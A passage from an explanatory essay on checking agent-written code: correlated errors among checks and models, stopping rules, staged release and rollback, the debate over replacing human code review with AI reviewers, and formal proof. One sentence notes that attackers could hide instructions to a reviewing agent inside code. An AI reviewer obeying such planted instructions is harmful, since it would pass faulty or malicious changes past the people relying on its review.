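0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. If all three miss the same defects, the share is still 30%, and the second and third checks have added nothing.

Most real cases probably lie between these. Imagine 1,000 defects, of which 200 come from a misunderstanding that none of the three checks can detect. Each check also misses 100 of the other 800, so it misses 300 in total, or 30%. If the misses among the 800 are independent, only one or two of those defects get past all three checks. Including the 200 from the misunderstanding, the three checks together miss about 20% of the defects, over seven times the 2.7% given by multiplying their miss rates. Checks with different weaknesses can also do better than independent ones. If no defect escapes more than two of the three checks,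 together they miss none.

Checks can share a weakness when they use the same model, or models that make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Hossain and colleagues found that their three leading models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Both figures come from tasks other than code review.

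*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested whether review by a model improves code, using 116 programming problems. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of them without review, 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts, and 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Self-review therefore produced most of the gain, and using a different model as the reviewer added about five points. But no reviewer improved Opus's drafts, and the reviewers couldn't run the code.

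A specification can also mislead everyone who works from it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 agent-written programs, using five agent systems and three programming languages. They ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

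Combining the programs was still worthwhile, though it helped far less than it would have if they had failed independently. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while the majority answer of three programs failed on an average of 131. With independent failures, that second average would have been below one. Most groups of three (11,844 of 17,296) never failed.

Checks that share test data can all miss the same fault. If every test customer pays in euros, for example, the ordinary tests, the comparison with the old billing system and the profile will all miss a fault in foreign-currency invoices. This is easy to overlook because the three results come from different tools and so look like separate evidence.

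The owner can look for shared weaknesses by running all three checks on the same 20 planted defects. If each check misses six and their misses are independent, an average of about 0.5 defects will escape all three. If four escape, the owner should find out what those four have in common. This test won't reveal a shared misunderstanding of the requirements unless someone plants one.

### Rules for stopping

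It is safer to decide in advance what to do about each possible result, because an owner who has spent weeks on checks and promised customers a release on Monday will be tempted to excuse any problems found on Friday.

For the random sample of 60 ordinary functions, the owner might call a defect serious if it could lose money, expose data or destroy records. One serious defect stops the release, because a rate of one in 60 would mean about 45 such functions among the 2,700, and because the search for dangerous code should already have caught it. The owner then repeats that search, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and draws a new sample from the functions nobody has read. If a second serious defect turns up, the owner rejects the software. A minor defect, such as a mislabelled button, only goes on the repair list, though the owner may set a limit of three minor defects before the sample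 fails.

Investigations also need a time limit. If eight hours of work don't settle what happens when the payment provider replies late, the owner keeps the limit on refunds or leaves refunds out of the first release. When every planned check is complete and nothing has triggered a stop, the owner should decide on that evidence. Otherwise they may keep checking until they find something or lose patience.

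An owner who finds that a stopping rule is wrong can change it, record the change and report the result under both the old and new rules, so that others can see whether the change altered the decision. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* handled a similar problem this way. It registered its plan before the main test, then found that 11 of its 90 patches had the wrong label. It corrected the labels, listed the correction as a departure from the plan and reported the results with both the original and corrected labels.

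### Releasing in stages

Some faults will get past every check. A limited release makes them cheaper by exposing fewer customers at first.

Suppose the company has 5,000 customers who receive 50,000 invoices a month, and an undiscovered fault overcharges one invoice in 500. A full release would produce about 100 wrong invoices in the first month. If only 5% of customers start with the new service, they will receive 2,500 invoices, about five of them wrong. The probability of at least one wrong invoice is 99%, so the owner has a good chance of discovering the fault. A fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing in that month.

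These chances also depend on which customers try the software first. Volunteers with small, simple accounts may never use the faulty code, so the owner should include a customer who pays in another currency and continue the trial past the end of a month. Jarmak recommends giving agents more authority over one type of action at a time, because good results with one type aren't evidence about another. The owner can release features the same way, starting with viewing invoices and adding refunds later.

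The owner also needs a way to notice wrong invoices. The old billing system could keep calculating the same invoices every night, and a monitor could alert a person to any difference between the two systems' results. Monitors can be misleading, as the healthcare owner's was, so the owner should test this one by planting one wrong total and confirming that the alert arrives.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when something goes wrong. The owner should practise it before the release, since the old version may not be able to read data saved by the new one. The means of recovery must also survive the failure. Jarmak describes an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. The invoicing service's backups therefore need to be kept in a separate account, where neither the service nor the agent can delete them.

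Rollback restores the earlier version of the program, but it can't undo everything the newer version did. The company can repay an overcharge, but it may never recover a refund sent to a fraudster, and it can't make an invoice private again after another customer has read it. A limited release may reduce the number of customers exposed from 5,000 to 250, but it doesn't make any harm to those 250 easier to reverse.

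Design changes can make some of these harms reversible. For example, the service could hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, and wait a day before paying refunds. A delay doesn't help once the wrong customer has opened an invoice, so the claim about permissions needs the strongest evidence before release.

### The case for ending human review

Some researchers think people should stop reading most agent-written code. In *The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, Martin Monperrus argues that agents can serve every goal of code review, that human approval has become a formality, and that human reviewers can't keep up with agents. He bases this argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

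The goals Monperrus considers are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. He points out that agents can read the whole project as well as the diff, run the tests, and write explanations on demand. He also notes that agents' success rate on SWE-bench tasks rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, though that benchmark measures how well agents repair code, not how well they review it.

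Results for AI code review are less impressive. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 55 wrong patches, and even the best combination of model and effort setting accepted 45% of them. These were hard cases, because every patch had passed the benchmark's original tests. Nobody tested people on the same patches, but they might have done no better, since the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden defects.

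To counter shared blind spots, Monperrus proposes requiring several agents with different models and instructions to agree before a change goes ahead. The experiments on shared errors suggest that this would help, but less than it would if the agents made errors independently. He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that no complete defence exists.

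Unstated intent is a harder problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the written request may not have required the behavior that the failing test checked. A reviewer who has only the request can't be expected to know about that behavior. Monperrus would have people review changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, and would have agents refer cases to people when uncertain. But an agent has no reason to refer a case because of a requirement it hasn't seen. A colleague who remembers a customer's complaint might notice the problem, although many human reviewers wouldn't know about the requirement either.

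Agents also currently seem to serve some goals of code review less than others. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers commented mostly on defects and code improvements, while human reviewers' comments also dealt with understanding, testing and sharing knowledge. This finding describes current practice, and a team could ask its agents for more explanations.

The evidence that approval has become a formality is fairly strong. Monperrus argues that people approve agents' code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. At the company He and colleagues studied, about half of pull requests received only a silent approval. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, agrees that reviewers can't be the last defence against every bug, but he objects to replacing them with AI reviewers that share the blind spots of the code's author.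 He would rely instead on automated checks that every release must pass. His employer, Octopus Deploy, sells tools for releasing software.

The risk of poor reviews is also a reason to review fewer changes and give each one more attention. Farrag and Saber cite research on three open-source projects in which components with little participation in reviews had more defects after release. This suggests that attentive review helped, though it doesn't prove that thin reviews caused the defects.

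People would still be responsible for software that no person had approved. Farrag and Saber found that Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates changes and records its own approval, while Cursor's terms make the user responsible for that evaluation. If the product approves a faulty refund function, the software's owner may be responsible for a judgment that no person made. Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must take legal responsibility.

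His claim about capacity is the hardest to dispute, but it shows only that a team can't read everything. The owner of the invoicing service read 360 functions, or 12% of the total, and a team could keep spending a fixed number of hours on reading however much code its agents write. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a developer's essay, draws the opposite conclusion from the same limit on capacity. Because nobody can properly maintain 30,000 new lines of dense code a day, it recommends an architecture that keeps each change small enough for a person to understand. The essay rejects having AI supervise AI in critical systems, but gives no sources for the failures at Amazon and Microsoft that it attributes to this practice.

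In practice, the two sides disagree about less than the paper's title suggests. Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes and new architecture, which would probably include much of the work on the invoicing service's 300 functions that handle money, permissions or deletion. They disagree mainly about the other 2,700 functions.

### What people lose when agents write the code

People who stop reading the code may also stop understanding it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe, then tested how well they understood the code. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so the student had to write or adapt the code. Both used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

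Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| What the question asked | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of two versions is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this part for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
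| What would happen if this part changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

On the second question, students with the agent scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they could barely recognise their own code. They predicted the effect of a change about as well as the other students, which may matter more to an owner than remembering names.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help, and the two groups did about equally well. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the agent's better starting code raised scores by about 18 percentage points, while weaker understanding lowered them by about 20, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that agents reduced understanding, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but not the level of understanding.

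Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 77.7% on the questions, while those who accepted changes automatically scored 61.5%. But these groups had only seven and six people, and the file-by-file group already knew more about web programming. That group still scored below the chatbot group's average.

The study therefore doesn't settle the dispute about review. It compared using an agent with writing code by hand, and the results suggest that approving diffs may preserve less understanding than defenders of human review hope. The participants were students working on a small game, so the effect may differ for experienced developers on a large system. An owner who wants someone to be able to repair the invoicing service without an agent could have that person write a small change by hand every month.

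### Proof instead of reading

Formal proof could remove the need to read the code. A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program does it for every input the specification covers. Hickey (2026) proposes in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* that agents write the specification, the program and the proof. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and people would read only the specification, which might be 25 lines long for a program of thousands of lines.

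Having an agent specify and verify its own code may be affordable. In a test on five small systems components, it always cost more than having the agent only write the code, but never more than 2.9 times as much. The test used one model and ran each case three times. Other parts of the proposal are less certain. Hickey's 90% reduction in human review is an estimate, and a planned experiment on how easily people can read such specifications has no results yet.

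A proof is only as useful as its specification. If the specification requires only that refunds never exceed payments, a service that refuses every refund satisfies it. Hickey proposes several safeguards against weak specifications. One is to put deliberate bugs into the program and check that the proof fails each time. If a version that refuses every refund still has a valid proof, the specification is too weak. Another is to have a separate agent take examples from the original request, such as a refund of 20 euros on a payment of 70, and prove that the specification requires the right result for each.

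These safeguards can't determine details the request leaves out, such as how often a late fee applies, so someone still has to read the specification and notice any wrong guess. A single reader may well miss one, but the specification is only 25 lines long, so the owner, the accountant and the head of finance each have time to read it separately.
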